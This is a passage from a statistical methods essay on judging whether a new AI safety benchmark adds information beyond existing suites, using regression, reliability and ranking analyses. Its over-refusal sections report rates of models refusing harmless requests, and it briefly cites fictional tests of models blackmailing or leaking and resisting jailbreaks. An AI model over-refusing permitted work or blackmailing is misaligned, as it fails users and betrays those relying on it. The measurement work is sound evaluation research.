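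The group with the fourth refusal benchmark should therefore compare it with each part of HarmBench as well as with the total. Suppose its fictional requests correlate at 0.85 with the contextual items, 0.60 with the standard items and 0.35 with the copyright items. If the three parts vary equally between models and correlate with each other as Stewart and colleagues estimated, the new benchmark's correlation with HarmBench's total would be about 0.70. The benchmark would pass the group's redundancy threshold, even though the 99 contextual items already in the suite rank models in nearly the same order.

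## Testing whether the new score improves prediction

A benchmark can be reliable, independent of capability and unlike anything in the suite, and still be no more useful than the apology counter. To rule this out, the research group has to show that the new score improves prediction of a criterion. The criterion in the example below is how often the paid testers, given an afternoon, fail to get usable help with a crime, so a higher rate means a safer model.

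### Prediction with and without the new score

The standard method is hierarchical regression, which adds predictors in an order chosen beforehand.

1. Predict the criterion from everything the developer already has, such as capability, release date and the old refusal scores. Record R².
2. Add the new score and record R² again.
3. Subtract the first R² from the second. The difference is the gain.

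With one suite average and one new score, the gain depends on three correlations. Let a be the correlation between the suite and the criterion, b the correlation between the suite and the new score, and c the correlation between the new score and the criterion. Then

gain = (c − ab)² / (1 − b²)

Suppose a is 0.60, so the suite alone explains 0.36 of the variance, and c is 0.50.

| Correlation between suite and new score | R² with suite alone | R² with both | Gain | Partial correlation |
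|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.360 | 0.361 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.391 | 0.031 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 0.360 | 0.473 | 0.113 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the new score's overlap with the suite is enough to produce a correlation of 0.60 × 0.80, or 0.48, with the criterion. The actual correlation is 0.50, so the new score adds almost nothing to the prediction. Because the correlation is 0.50 in all three rows, a builder who reported only that figure would make the benchmark look equally useful in each.

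The last column gives the partial correlation between the new score and the criterion after controlling for the suite, using the same formula as the earlier check on release date. Its square is the gain as a share of the variance that the suite left unexplained. In the bottom row, the partial correlation is 0.42, and its square is 0.113/0.640, or 0.18. A partial correlation always looks more impressive than the corresponding gain, so the group should report both.

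The new score's weight in the regression should also have the expected sign. If the suite and the new score correlated at 0.95 in this example, the gain would be 0.05, larger than at 0.80, but the new score would get a negative weight, meaning that among models with the same suite score, those that did better on the new benchmark would be easier for the testers to exploit. This pattern, which psychologists call suppression, is occasionally real, but in a small panel it is more likely to be due to chance.

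Reversing the order of the last two steps shows whether the new benchmark could replace the old ones. In *Resilience or hope?*, Morote, Hjemdal and colleagues (2017) did this with questionnaires from 762 Peruvian adults. They predicted anxiety and depression from age and sex, then stressful life events, then a resilience scale and a hope scale, and repeated the analysis with the two scales swapped. The resilience scale improved prediction more when added last than the hope scale did, though one part of the hope scale still made its own contribution. In the top row of our table, the new score alone explains 0.25 and adding the suite raises this to 0.361, so the new benchmark can't replace the suite, although the suite can replace the new benchmark.

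### Testing on models left out of the fit

With 20 models and a suite that explains 0.36, a new score made of random numbers would raise R² by about 0.036 on average (0.64/18), more than the real gain in the middle row. The group should therefore measure the gain on models that it didn't use to fit the regressions:

1. Set aside all the models from one developer.
2. Fit both regressions, with and without the new score, to the remaining models. Calculate any averages or factor scores from these models only.
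3. Predict the criterion for the models set aside and record the squared errors.
4. Repeat for every developer, then subtract the mean squared error with the new score from the mean squared error without it.

If the criterion has a variance of 1, the result is the gain in out-of-sample R². The gain can be negative, which means that estimating another weight hurt prediction more than the new score helped. Resampling developers gives an interval for the gain.

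The number of models limits how small a contribution this test can detect. By Fisher's formula, the test needs about 43 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting the partial correlation of 0.42, about 160 for 0.22 and about 4,500 for 0.04. A group with 20 models can detect only a very large contribution, and it should combine the three old refusal benchmarks into one predictor so that it has fewer weights to estimate.

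### When noise looks like added information

As the thermometer example showed, a new score can improve prediction without measuring a new construct. Suppose the old and new scores both measure refusal, each with a reliability of 0.7 and independent errors, and the criterion correlates at 0.7 with refusal itself.

- Each score correlates with the criterion at 0.7 × √0.7, or 0.586, so the old score alone explains 0.343 of the variance.
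- The two scores correlate with each other at 0.7.
- Together they explain 2 × 0.343/(1 + 0.7), or 0.404.

The gain is 0.06, and it would appear on new models too. Doubling the length of the old benchmark would produce the same gain. Its reliability would rise to 0.82 by the Spearman–Brown formula, and it would then explain 0.49 × 0.82, or 0.404, of the variance.

In this example, an ordinary significance test with 20 models would wrongly indicate a separate contribution from the new score about 24% of the time. With 100 models, it would do so about 87% of the time, compared with the usual error rate of 5%. The problem is smaller if the first step includes every old measure of the construct. An average of three such refusal benchmarks has a reliability of 0.875, and a fourth would add only 0.014 to the explained variance.

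Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the mistake with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. The two correlated at 0.49 over 120 days. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Ice cream sales appeared to make their own contribution to the deaths in 92% of 10,000 runs of the simulation.

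In their calculations for 30 cases and correlations of 0.6, the error rate was 12% at a reliability of 0.4 and 7% at 0.8. For 30,000 cases and correlations of 0.2, the rates were 76% and 25%. A panel of 30 AI models is near the safer end of this range, but a panel that small can miss real contributions. An analysis of thousands of leaderboard entries would be much more prone to false positives.

Two benchmarks can measure the same construct even if each remains significant when the other is in the regression. With reliabilities of 0.8, 300 cases and a correlation of 0.5 between construct and criterion, two measures of the same construct both remain significant more than 65% of the time. Similarly, a new benchmark is not necessarily better than an old one when only the new one is significant, because one can just reach significance while the other just misses it. The correct test compares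 their two contributions directly.

### Correcting for noise in the old scores

With only one score per construct, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend assuming a range of reliabilities and checking when the conclusion changes. For a single suite average, the formula for the gain leads to a shortcut. The new score's contribution disappears if the suite's reliability is

ab / c

In the three rows of the first table, this comes to 0.96, 0.72 and 0.36. A suite average could easily have a reliability below 0.96, so the tiny gain in the top row is not evidence of a new construct. Noise could explain the whole gain in the bottom row only if the suite were extremely noisy. In the example of two measures of refusal, the formula gives 0.70, which is exactly the old score's reliability, so the whole gain is due to noise.

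The reliability in this calculation has to be the share of the old score's variance that comes from the construct, excluding method effects. Suppose an old multiple-choice refusal benchmark has a split-half reliability of 0.95, but 25% of its variance comes from how models handle multiple-choice questions. Only 70% of its variance then reflects refusal, so controlling for it would leave about as much of refusal uncontrolled as controlling for a free-text benchmark with a reliability of 0.70. The group should therefore try values well below the split-half figure.

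With several scores per construct, a latent-variable model can estimate the noise from the data. It treats each score as the sum of a construct and an error, and runs the regression on the estimated constructs instead of the scores. Westfall and Yarkoni compared this method with ordinary regression on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did many everyday things. Three traits, including extraversion, were meant to be the same in both questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of a trait often seemed to contribute separately to predicting behaviour, but in latent-variable models they almost never did. Honesty-humility, which only one questionnaire measures, helped to predict some behaviours under both methods.

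Gomez and Brown (2024), in *Incremental Validity of ADHD Dimensions in the Predictions of Emotional Symptoms*, describe a version of this method by Feng and Hancock that gives the gain directly. For the fourth benchmark, it would work like this:

1. Put the constructs in order: capability, refusal of direct requests, refusal of fictional requests.
2. Regress each construct on the ones before it, and scale what is left over to a variance of 1.
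3. Estimate the effect of each leftover part on the criterion.
4. Square that effect. The result is the gain in R² for the construct, free of random error if the model is right.

Gomez and Brown applied it to ratings of 214 Australian adolescents. In the parents' ratings, impulsivity explained 16% of the variance in conduct problems after controlling for gender, and hyperactivity explained another 14%. Inattention added nothing detectable. They first checked that the three constructs were distinguishable by confirming that no interval for a correlation between any two included 1. The group should do the same for direct and fictional refusal, because if the interval includes 1, there may be no separate construct to test. The final models fitted poorly (CFI between 0.83 and 0.86). Gomez and Brown say the results don't depend on good fit, but a poorly fitting model may not have separated construct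 from error well, so the percentages are rough.

The gain is also easy to miscalculate in these models. In *R-squared change in structural equation models with latent variables and missing data*, Hayes (2021) explains that removing a construct and refitting the model can change the estimates for the remaining constructs. One user of a common statistics program got a negative gain this way. Hayes provides software functions that avoid the problem.

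Latent-variable models need many more cases than ordinary regression. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with strongly overlapping constructs, detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% power took about 80 cases when the control was measured without error, 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 when its reliability was 0.4. The largest panel in the safety studies above had 192 AI models, many of them closely related. Most groups will have to rely on the simpler check with assumed reliabilities and say that they can't distinguish a new construct from a better measurement of an old one.

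### Agent benchmarks and three outside outcomes

Wang and colleagues tested whether agent-safety scores predict anything beyond what capability predicts. Their three outcomes came from outside the benchmarks they studied: success on 40 customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in 100 fictional decisions, and refusing 50 forbidden requests under three jailbreak prompts. The table shows partial rank correlations controlling for MMLU and GPQA, on 19 to 21 models.

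| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

No safety score had a detectable relation to task success. But with 18 models, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its size is at least about 0.62. A score with a correlation of 0.62 would explain 38% of the variance that capability leaves unexplained, more than twice the share in the best row of our first table. When Wang and colleagues resampled developers, the interval for the correlation between AgentHarm and task success ran from −0.79 to 0.23, so the relation could be strongly negative.

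Task success is not a criterion for safety, since a model can be excellent at changing a customer's order and equally willing to help a fraudster. Wang and colleagues use task success as a discriminant check, to see whether safety scores are unrelated to ordinary competence. The builder of a safety benchmark should hope for a weak relation, because a strong one would suggest that the benchmark still measures some capability that MMLU and GPQA miss. If a new refusal benchmark doesn't improve the prediction of task success, that isn't evidence against its usefulness for safety.

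Avoiding blackmail and leaks is closer to a safety outcome, though the scenarios are fictional. The partial correlation of 0.37 for R-Judge depends on which R-Judge score is used. On the 18 models with complete results, it was 0.41 with specificity, 0.19 with balanced accuracy and −0.46 with recall, although all three scores come from the same answers. On a larger panel of 25 models, the partial correlation with specificity was 0.23, below the 0.30 that Wang and colleagues had set as the minimum for collecting more R-Judge data. They treat all the results for this outcome as exploratory, since a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.4 only about 35% of the time.

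The only large correlation is between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance (0.72). Capability alone explains less than 1% of the variance in jailbreak resistance on these models, so adding AgentHarm would raise the explained share to roughly half. A general tendency to refuse doesn't seem to explain the correlation, because AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how often models refused harmless requests.

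The resampled interval of 0.17 to 0.97 excludes zero, but it would include zero, running from −0.22 to 0.90, if the two models without a valid AgentHarm result had both scored 0.90 for safety.

This is also weak evidence of added prediction because the two tests measure nearly the same thing. Both check whether a model complies with harmful requests, and OpenAI models grade both. Wang and colleagues gave seven AI models neutral descriptions of the tests to classify, and all seven put both under blocking harm. The researchers therefore count the result as evidence of convergent validity.

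The same 0.72 could be a reason to add AgentHarm to one suite and leave it out of another. A developer who treats jailbreak resistance as the outcome could say that AgentHarm predicts it well, but if the jailbreak test were already in the suite, the same figure would be a sign of overlap. Wang and colleagues controlled only for capability, so their results can't show what AgentHarm would add for a developer who already runs three refusal benchmarks.

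### Predicting the new benchmark from the old ones

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, proposes a protocol for groups that have no outside criterion. The protocol combines a structural test with a predictive one and needs only the models' scores and release dates.

1. *Structure.* Remove the effect of release date from every benchmark and run a factor analysis. Check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
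2. *Prediction.* Predict the new benchmark from the others, once using their plain average and once using several factor scores. Check whether the factors predict it better on models left out of the fit.

Zhu tried this on four economic benchmarks, which test professional and agentic work such as customer service in a bank. The data came from a public leaderboard, with 96 model configurations (a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The two tests gave different answers. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form one of their own. But three factors predicted them better than a plain average did:

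| Predictors of the economic benchmarks | R² on configurations left out |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size information | 0.46 |
| Plain average of the other 11 benchmarks | 0.77 |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 0.81 |

The gain from using factors was 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Counting each base model only once, or using two, four or five factors, gave almost the same result, though the gain varied from 0.021 to 0.059.

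The type of regression mattered much more. These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. With two methods based on decision trees, the plain average did better, by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu relies more on the linear methods because they predicted better overall, which is reasonable for 96 rows of data, but whether the factors beat the plain average still depends on that choice. The factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the gain isn't specific to the economic benchmarks.

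The larger problem for a group with a new benchmark is that the second test measures overlap with old benchmarks. If they predict the new one well, they share structure with it, which can't show that the new one adds information. An exact copy of an old benchmark could pass, because factors might reproduce it better than a plain average does. It might even pass the first test, since two near-identical benchmarks can form their own factor. A benchmark of something entirely new would probably fail both tests, because nothing in the suite would predict it or share a factor with it, and Zhu's rule would then class it as a repeat measurement of general progress.

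Zhu recognises most of this, noting that the second test requires related benchmarks in the set and that a benchmark for a construct the set doesn't cover needs an external criterion. The paper also says that whether an economic benchmark adds information is a separate question. The protocol is best used to find out whether a leaderboard's single average hides useful detail.

The share of variance that is both repeatable and new, which the first section calculated as reliability minus R², is more relevant here. Zhu doesn't report reliabilities, but if they were 0.90 for the economic benchmarks, the share would be 0.90 − 0.77 = 0.13 with the plain average and 0.09 with three factors. For GDPval, the test of professional tasks, the factors explained 88% of the variance, which would leave only 0.02.

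The new score could explain more than 13% of a criterion's variance. After removing what the average explains, 0.23 of the score's variance remains, of which 0.13 is repeatable and 0.10 is noise. If a criterion depended only on the repeatable part, the score could explain up to 0.13/0.23, or 57%, of the criterion's variance. It would add nothing if the criterion were unrelated to that part.

### Which outcomes could serve as criteria

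The safety outcome that the scores are used to predict should matter in itself, differ between models and come from a different source than the benchmark scores. No single outcome does well on all three.

| Criterion | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed incidents | Closest to actual harm | Rare, and reports depend on how many people use a model and who is looking |
| Findings of human testers | Testers can try approaches that no benchmark contains | Results depend on their skill, time and tools |
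| Misbehaviour rate in real conversations | Common enough to count | Usually only the developer has the data |
| Misbehaviour rate in replayed public conversations | Outsiders can measure it | Still a test, with an automated grader |

Incident counts are noisy because they are small. Suppose models average four confirmed cases of misuse per million conversations, the standard deviation of their true rates is 2, and each has had a million conversations. Chance alone gives the counts a variance of about 4, equal to the true variance, so the criterion's reliability is only 0.5. The gain of 0.113 in the first table would shrink to 0.056, and detecting it would take about 110 models instead of 43. Noise in the old scores, by contrast, creates false gains.

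Incidents also depend on the whole product, not just the model. A company may put a filter around a model or close abusive accounts, so a model that rarely refuses could still have few incidents. The group should compare models under similar safeguards or include the safeguards in the first step of the regression.

Human testing is probably the most practical criterion for the fourth refusal benchmark. To make the results comparable, every model should get the same number of hours of testing, and testers should rotate between models without knowing the benchmark scores. They also shouldn't use the benchmark's own 300 fictional requests. If they did, the new score would predict their success very well, but that would mean little because both would be based on the same prompts.

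The exposure figures that Yu and colleagues calculate have the same defect when used as a criterion. Their formula includes the benchmark's own failure rate, so that rate would be used partly to predict itself.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict how models behave in use. It cites a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Both studies show room for better measures, but neither tests whether a particular new benchmark would improve prediction.

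*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) compares predictions of how often a model will misbehave with what happened after release. The researchers have a new model write the next reply in past conversations with real users, count each kind of misbehaviour in these replies, and apply the same measurement to real conversations after release. The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at any data on its use.

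*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 92% of the time about whether the rate would rise or fall. Predictions from a set of deliberately challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is direct evidence that a prompt set designed to be difficult can be a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

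The study also compared the simulation with a simple baseline of the kind Sechrest asked for, the previous production rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* reports that the simulation had a smaller error than this baseline in eight of 11 cases, again counting only large changes. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would win eight or more cases by chance about 11% of the time, so its advantage is plausible but not well established. The simulation also benefits from using the same kind of conversations and the same measurement as the outcome. If an automated grader misjudged certain replies, it would make the same mistakes before and after release, and the forecast would still look accurate.

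Challenging prompts are also used to test what a model does in very rare situations. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* presents its method as a complement to targeted evaluations and human testing. If a dangerous behaviour appeared in none of 1.3 million conversations, the upper end of a 95% interval for its true rate would still be about 2.3 per million. Production rates are therefore a good criterion for benchmarks of common failures, such as misleading a user about finished work, but a poor one for a benchmark of help with biological weapons.

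A developer with such data could run the two-step regression on changes between releases. The first step would predict the new rate of each kind of misbehaviour from its old rate and the simulation, and the second would add the change in the benchmark score. This uses many outcomes from a few models, but the outcomes for one model aren't independent, so the developer should test the regression on a release that wasn't used to fit it.

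Outside groups usually can't get private conversations. OpenAI therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that it predicted real failure rates surprisingly well. The group with the fourth benchmark could replay WildChat conversations with its whole panel and use the resulting rates as a criterion. WildChat would need to contain enough harmful requests framed as fiction, or the criterion would barely measure the behaviour that the benchmark tests.

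A criterion from one setting may also be wrong for another. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that wants to compare models for giving guidance to citizens but has no suitable Norwegian safety benchmark. The paper offers a way to check that a comparative safety score behaves sensibly, but says that this doesn't prove the score reflects safety in actual use. The agency has to establish that itself. Our developer could do the equivalent by recording testers' results and confirmed misuse in the same form for every release, starting before anyone proposes a fifth refusal benchmark.

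## Benchmarks that found something new and benchmarks that only re-ranked models

A new safety benchmark will almost always rank some models differently from existing benchmarks. This re-ranking doesn't by itself show that the benchmark measures something new, because noise alone causes a lot of it. The research group first needs to know how many rank changes to expect between two tests of the same thing.

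### How much re-ranking comes from noise

Suppose two models would refuse 80% and 83% of an endless supply of harmful requests. On a benchmark of 200 items, the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.83 × 0.17/200), or 3.9 percentage points, which is larger than the true gap of 3. The worse model comes out ahead about 22% of the time. With 2,000 items, the standard error is 1.2 points and the two swap places less than 1% of the time. (This treats the two models' results as independent. Models tend to fail on the same items, which makes swaps somewhat rarer.)

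Noise affects both benchmarks in a comparison. If the old and new benchmarks each have 200 items and measure exactly the same thing, they will still rank this pair of models in opposite orders 34% of the time (2 × 0.22 × 0.78).

When scores across a whole panel of models are roughly normally distributed, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite orders is ½ − arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between their scores. If the benchmarks measure the same construct and are equally reliable, r equals that reliability.

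| Reliability of both benchmarks | Pairs in opposite orders | Number among 20 models (190 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 19 |
| 0.90 | 14% | 27 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 39 |
| 0.70 | 25% | 48 |

A group could therefore announce that its benchmark reverses 27 pairs of models when a second copy of the old benchmark would have done the same. Splitting the old benchmark shows how many reversals to expect from noise:

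1. Divide the old benchmark's items into two random halves, rank the models on each half, and count the pairs in opposite orders.
2. Draw the same number of items from the new benchmark, rank the models on them, and count the pairs in the opposite order to one of the old halves.
3. Repeat both steps a thousand times and compare the average counts.

The samples have to be the same size because shorter tests are noisier. If the group compared the two full benchmarks instead, the noise level estimated from the halves would be too high and could hide a real difference. The group should also split the new benchmark into halves, because noise in the new scores reverses the order of more pairs of models.

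Suppose the two halves of an old 300-item refusal benchmark rank 18% of model pairs in opposite orders. If a new set of 150 fictional requests reverses 20% of pairs relative to the old benchmark, noise is enough to explain the reversals. If it reverses 35%, something besides noise has changed, but it could still be the format, the grader or the difficulty of the requests.

### Fresh prompts for old tests

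*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a system that writes new prompts for existing kinds of safety test. Scores on the old tests have bunched near the top, and models may have seen the prompts in training. An AI model drafts new prompts from outside sources, such as Wikipedia and records of AI incidents, and the system keeps those that best distinguish between a set of models. The researchers then ranked up to 24 other models and compared the rankings with an older leaderboard that uses fixed prompts.

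They also generated each test three times, which gives a noise level much as random halves do.

| Test | Pairs in the same order, old and new prompts | Pairs in the same order, two new sets | Mean shift, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal (declining harmless requests) | 82% | 93% | 2.65 places |
| Hallucination | 78% | 87% | 3.50 places |
| Safety, against the average of nine old tests | 49% | 97% | 6.95 places |
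| Safety, against the seven old tests of refusal | 84% | 97% | not reported |
| Privacy (14 models) | 64% | 98% | 3.43 places |

Some of these percentages were converted from Kendall's tau, and the first and last figures for privacy were calculated from the published scores. If two rankings of 20 models were unrelated, a model's position would differ between them by 6.65 places on average.

Most of the change in the over-refusal rankings is probably ordinary re-ranking rather than noise. About 18% of model pairs changed order between the old and new tests (82.1% kept their order, before rounding), and noise in the new prompts accounts for about 7%. Noise in the old score could explain the rest only if that score's reliability were as low as about 0.73. Given how widely the models' scores are spread, that is the reliability of a single test of about 80 items, which is unlikely because the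 old score averages four tests.

But many of the reversals are between models that hardly differ. In the main results for 14 models, 18 of the 91 pairs change order, and in 12 of those the two models are within 2 points of each other on at least one of the tests. GPT-4o falls from third to ninth even though the share of harmless requests it answers rises from 94.4% to 96.1%. Nine of the 14 models answer more than 96% of the new prompts, so small differences move them several places. The other six reversals are larger, and three of them involve GPT-5 mini, which does worse on the new prompts than three models it beat on the old ones.

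On safety, the old and new rankings are almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.016. Deniz and colleagues trace this to the old average, which combines seven tests of whether a model refuses with two tests of whether its output contains harmful language. The two kinds of test relate to the new ranking in opposite directions. Using only the seven refusal tests raises tau to 0.67. The disagreement therefore shows a problem with the old average, but doesn't show that the new prompts measure a new construct.

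The near-zero figure also depends on one family of models. Tau recalculated from the published scores is −0.10 across all 24 models and 0.26 without the five Qwen 3.5 models. Those models hold roughly the last five places on the old average but rank near the top on the new prompts.

The new safety prompts separate models better than the old tests, with scores spanning 47.7 points instead of 14.1. The wider spread is useful for ranking models by refusal, but it is partly a result of selecting prompts on which models differ. A score of 68% therefore doesn't mean that a model gives harmful help in a third of ordinary cases. Some of the scores are also uncertain. The paper gives Gemma 3 27B a safety rate of 85.5% in its main results and 13.5% in a comparison of graders, apparently from the same grader and prompts. The first would put the model in the middle of the ranking and the second at the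 bottom.

Privacy shows the largest change that the mix of tests doesn't obviously explain. The noise estimate for this test is too low, though, because its three versions differ only in the invented names and numbers inserted into fixed templates. The ranking also depends on which six tasks were chosen. GPT-5 mini never revealed personal details when asked to act as a database agent, but it did so 93.4% of the time when asked to paraphrase a document. It is debatable whether the paraphrasing result is a failure, since someone who asks for a paraphrase of a patient's record may well expect the name to stay in. The new test probably measures something different from existing tests, but it isn't clear that it measures privacy.

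### Over-refusal

Over-refusal benchmarks are the clearest case of a useful addition. XSTest and OR-Bench added harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. These requests exposed models that refuse indiscriminately, which score well on tests containing only harmful requests.

Averaging all the scores hides this failure again. If a suite weights four tests equally, three with harmful requests and one with harmless requests, a model that refuses everything scores 75%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to report separate scores and justify the weights in any average.

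It is less clear whether over-refusal is a second construct or refusal scored in reverse. If each model simply had a level of caution, the most cautious would refuse the most harmful requests and also the most harmless ones. An over-refusal benchmark would then give almost the same ranking as a refusal benchmark, upside down. The published correlations vary:

| Study | Correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |
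|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 134 models | −0.67 to −0.77 |
| Desai and colleagues, 53 models | −0.42 on average |
| The same study, models from October 2024 onwards | −0.30 on average |
| Deniz and colleagues, new prompts | −0.84 |

The item-level test can't distinguish two constructs from one construct scored in opposite directions. Giving models separate traits for refusal and over-refusal improved predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pairing of constructs, which seems to favour two constructs. But the one-trait version assumes that a model with a higher trait level is more likely to pass every item, so it predicts badly whenever two benchmarks rank models in opposite orders. Desai and colleagues point this out, and they reversed the scores of the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability tests, but they don't describe reversing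 the over-refusal scores.

The data are public, so the analysis would be easy to repeat. Someone could count a refusal as a pass on the harmless requests too, then fit both versions again. If the gain fell from 0.062 to about 0.02, the level found among refusal benchmarks, a single trait, caution, would be enough to explain the scores.

Individual models already provide some evidence against that. These are results from *SSP-Bench*:

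| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.7% | 98.7% |

The first two models are practically tied on harmful requests and almost 20 points apart on harmless ones. That alone doesn't prove that the harmless requests measure a second construct, because both models score near the maximum on harmful requests, which could hide a large difference in caution.

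The comparison between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4 is more convincing. Claude Haiku 4.5 does better by 6.5 points on harmful requests and by 7.6 points on harmless ones, and both gaps are more than five standard errors. A difference in caution alone would make a model better on one test and worse on the other, so Claude Haiku 4.5 must also be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least for these prompts.

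Models therefore seem to differ mostly in how cautious they are, and less in how well they distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Because of the second difference, a developer needs both the refusal score and the over-refusal score to rank them. If models differed only in caution, the refusal score would be enough to order them, and the developer would use the over-refusal score only to decide how much caution is too much. A simple measure of how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of request is its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones.

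Over-refusal tests can't all replace one another either. The new prompts in *SSP-Bench* ranked models similarly to OR-Bench (tau of 0.60), but their rankings had a weak negative correlation with XSTest's (−0.16). However, Desai and colleagues found that a single trait predicts results on different over-refusal benchmarks about as well as separate traits do. They also found that OR-Bench clearly fit better with the other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

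### BBQ and reasoning

BBQ is supposed to measure whether a model relies on social stereotypes. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might answer "John" because it associates strength with men, or because it is bad at noticing that information is missing.

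Burnell and colleagues found the first sign that reasoning matters for BBQ scores in 2023. Among 29 models, now very old, BBQ had a loading of 1.01 on the reasoning factor, higher than either mathematics test. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) BenchMIRT, Ai2's later item-level analysis of 100 models, found that BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. Reasoning thus accounts for about 72% of the variance in BBQ scores between models.

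Desai and colleagues used the earlier finding as a hypothesis and tested it on their own models. BBQ accuracy fitted the reasoning benchmarks better than the bias benchmarks by 0.15, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.23. The difference was 0.12 among older models and 0.18 among newer ones, so it isn't limited to weak models. However, bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, which makes it easier for any other group to look like a better fit.

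The problem comes partly from using accuracy as the score. Take two invented models answering questions where the text gives no answer:

| | Correct ("the text doesn't say") | Stereotyped answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Model Y | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Model X is more accurate, but all its mistakes follow the stereotype. Model Y makes twice as many mistakes, and they favour neither group. Subtracting the percentage of answers that go against the stereotype from the percentage that follow it gives 20 points for X and 0 for Y. This difference is closer than accuracy to what most people mean by bias. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often.

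This matters because BBQ is often the only bias benchmark reported for a model. Desai and colleagues looked at 11 commercial model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Only three reported a bias result, and all three used BBQ accuracy. BBQ was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A reader might mistake higher BBQ accuracy for less bias when the new model has mainly become better at reading the question.

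BBQ would look new in a suite that contained only refusal tests, but capability results already predict most of its ranking of models. A developer might still keep it, since a stereotyped answer can harm someone whatever caused it. In that case, the developer should report the bias score alongside accuracy and add another bias test that depends less on reasoning.

### DecodingTrust's fairness test and knowledge

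In DecodingTrust's fairness test, a model uses details such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score is the demographic parity difference, the gap between groups in the share of people the model predicts to be above $50,000. A smaller gap counts as fairer.

Suppose 30% of the men and 12% of the women in a dataset earn more than $50,000. A model that predicts every income correctly has an 18-point gap between men and women. One that answers "no" every time has a gap of zero and gets a perfect fairness score. A model that knows about real inequalities can therefore score worse than one that doesn't.

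The published correlations fit this explanation. Desai and colleagues found that the test correlates 0.14 more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (interval 0.05 to 0.24), and that more knowledgeable models tend to have larger gaps. The evidence is weaker than for BBQ because the researchers chose this hypothesis after noticing the correlation in the same data. The result was about the same for older and newer models, but these are two halves of one panel, so a new set of models would be a better test.

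Even if knowledge explains the score, the test may be worth running. If a bank used the model to estimate applicants' incomes, a large gap between men and women could affect who gets a loan, and it would matter little to the applicants whether prejudice or accurate statistics caused the gap. The score shows how a model treats groups in this kind of decision, but it doesn't establish that one model is less prejudiced than another in general.

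### WMDP and dangerous knowledge

WMDP, the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, is even more strongly related to capability than BBQ. In BenchMIRT, where a higher WMDP score means less of that knowledge, its correlation with general reasoning is −0.89. With 100 independent models, the confidence interval would be −0.92 to −0.84, which is entirely beyond the group's redundancy threshold of 0.8 in absolute value. Its correlation with the safety dimension is only 0.21 and not statistically significant.

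This result is roughly what we should expect for WMDP, though it would be a serious problem for a refusal benchmark. Someone who knows a lot of biology also knows more that could be misused, and the same is likely true of a model trained on scientific text. We should be suspicious of a test of dangerous knowledge that had no relation to general knowledge. WMDP measures a capability that happens to be dangerous, so its agreement with other capability tests is evidence of convergent validity.

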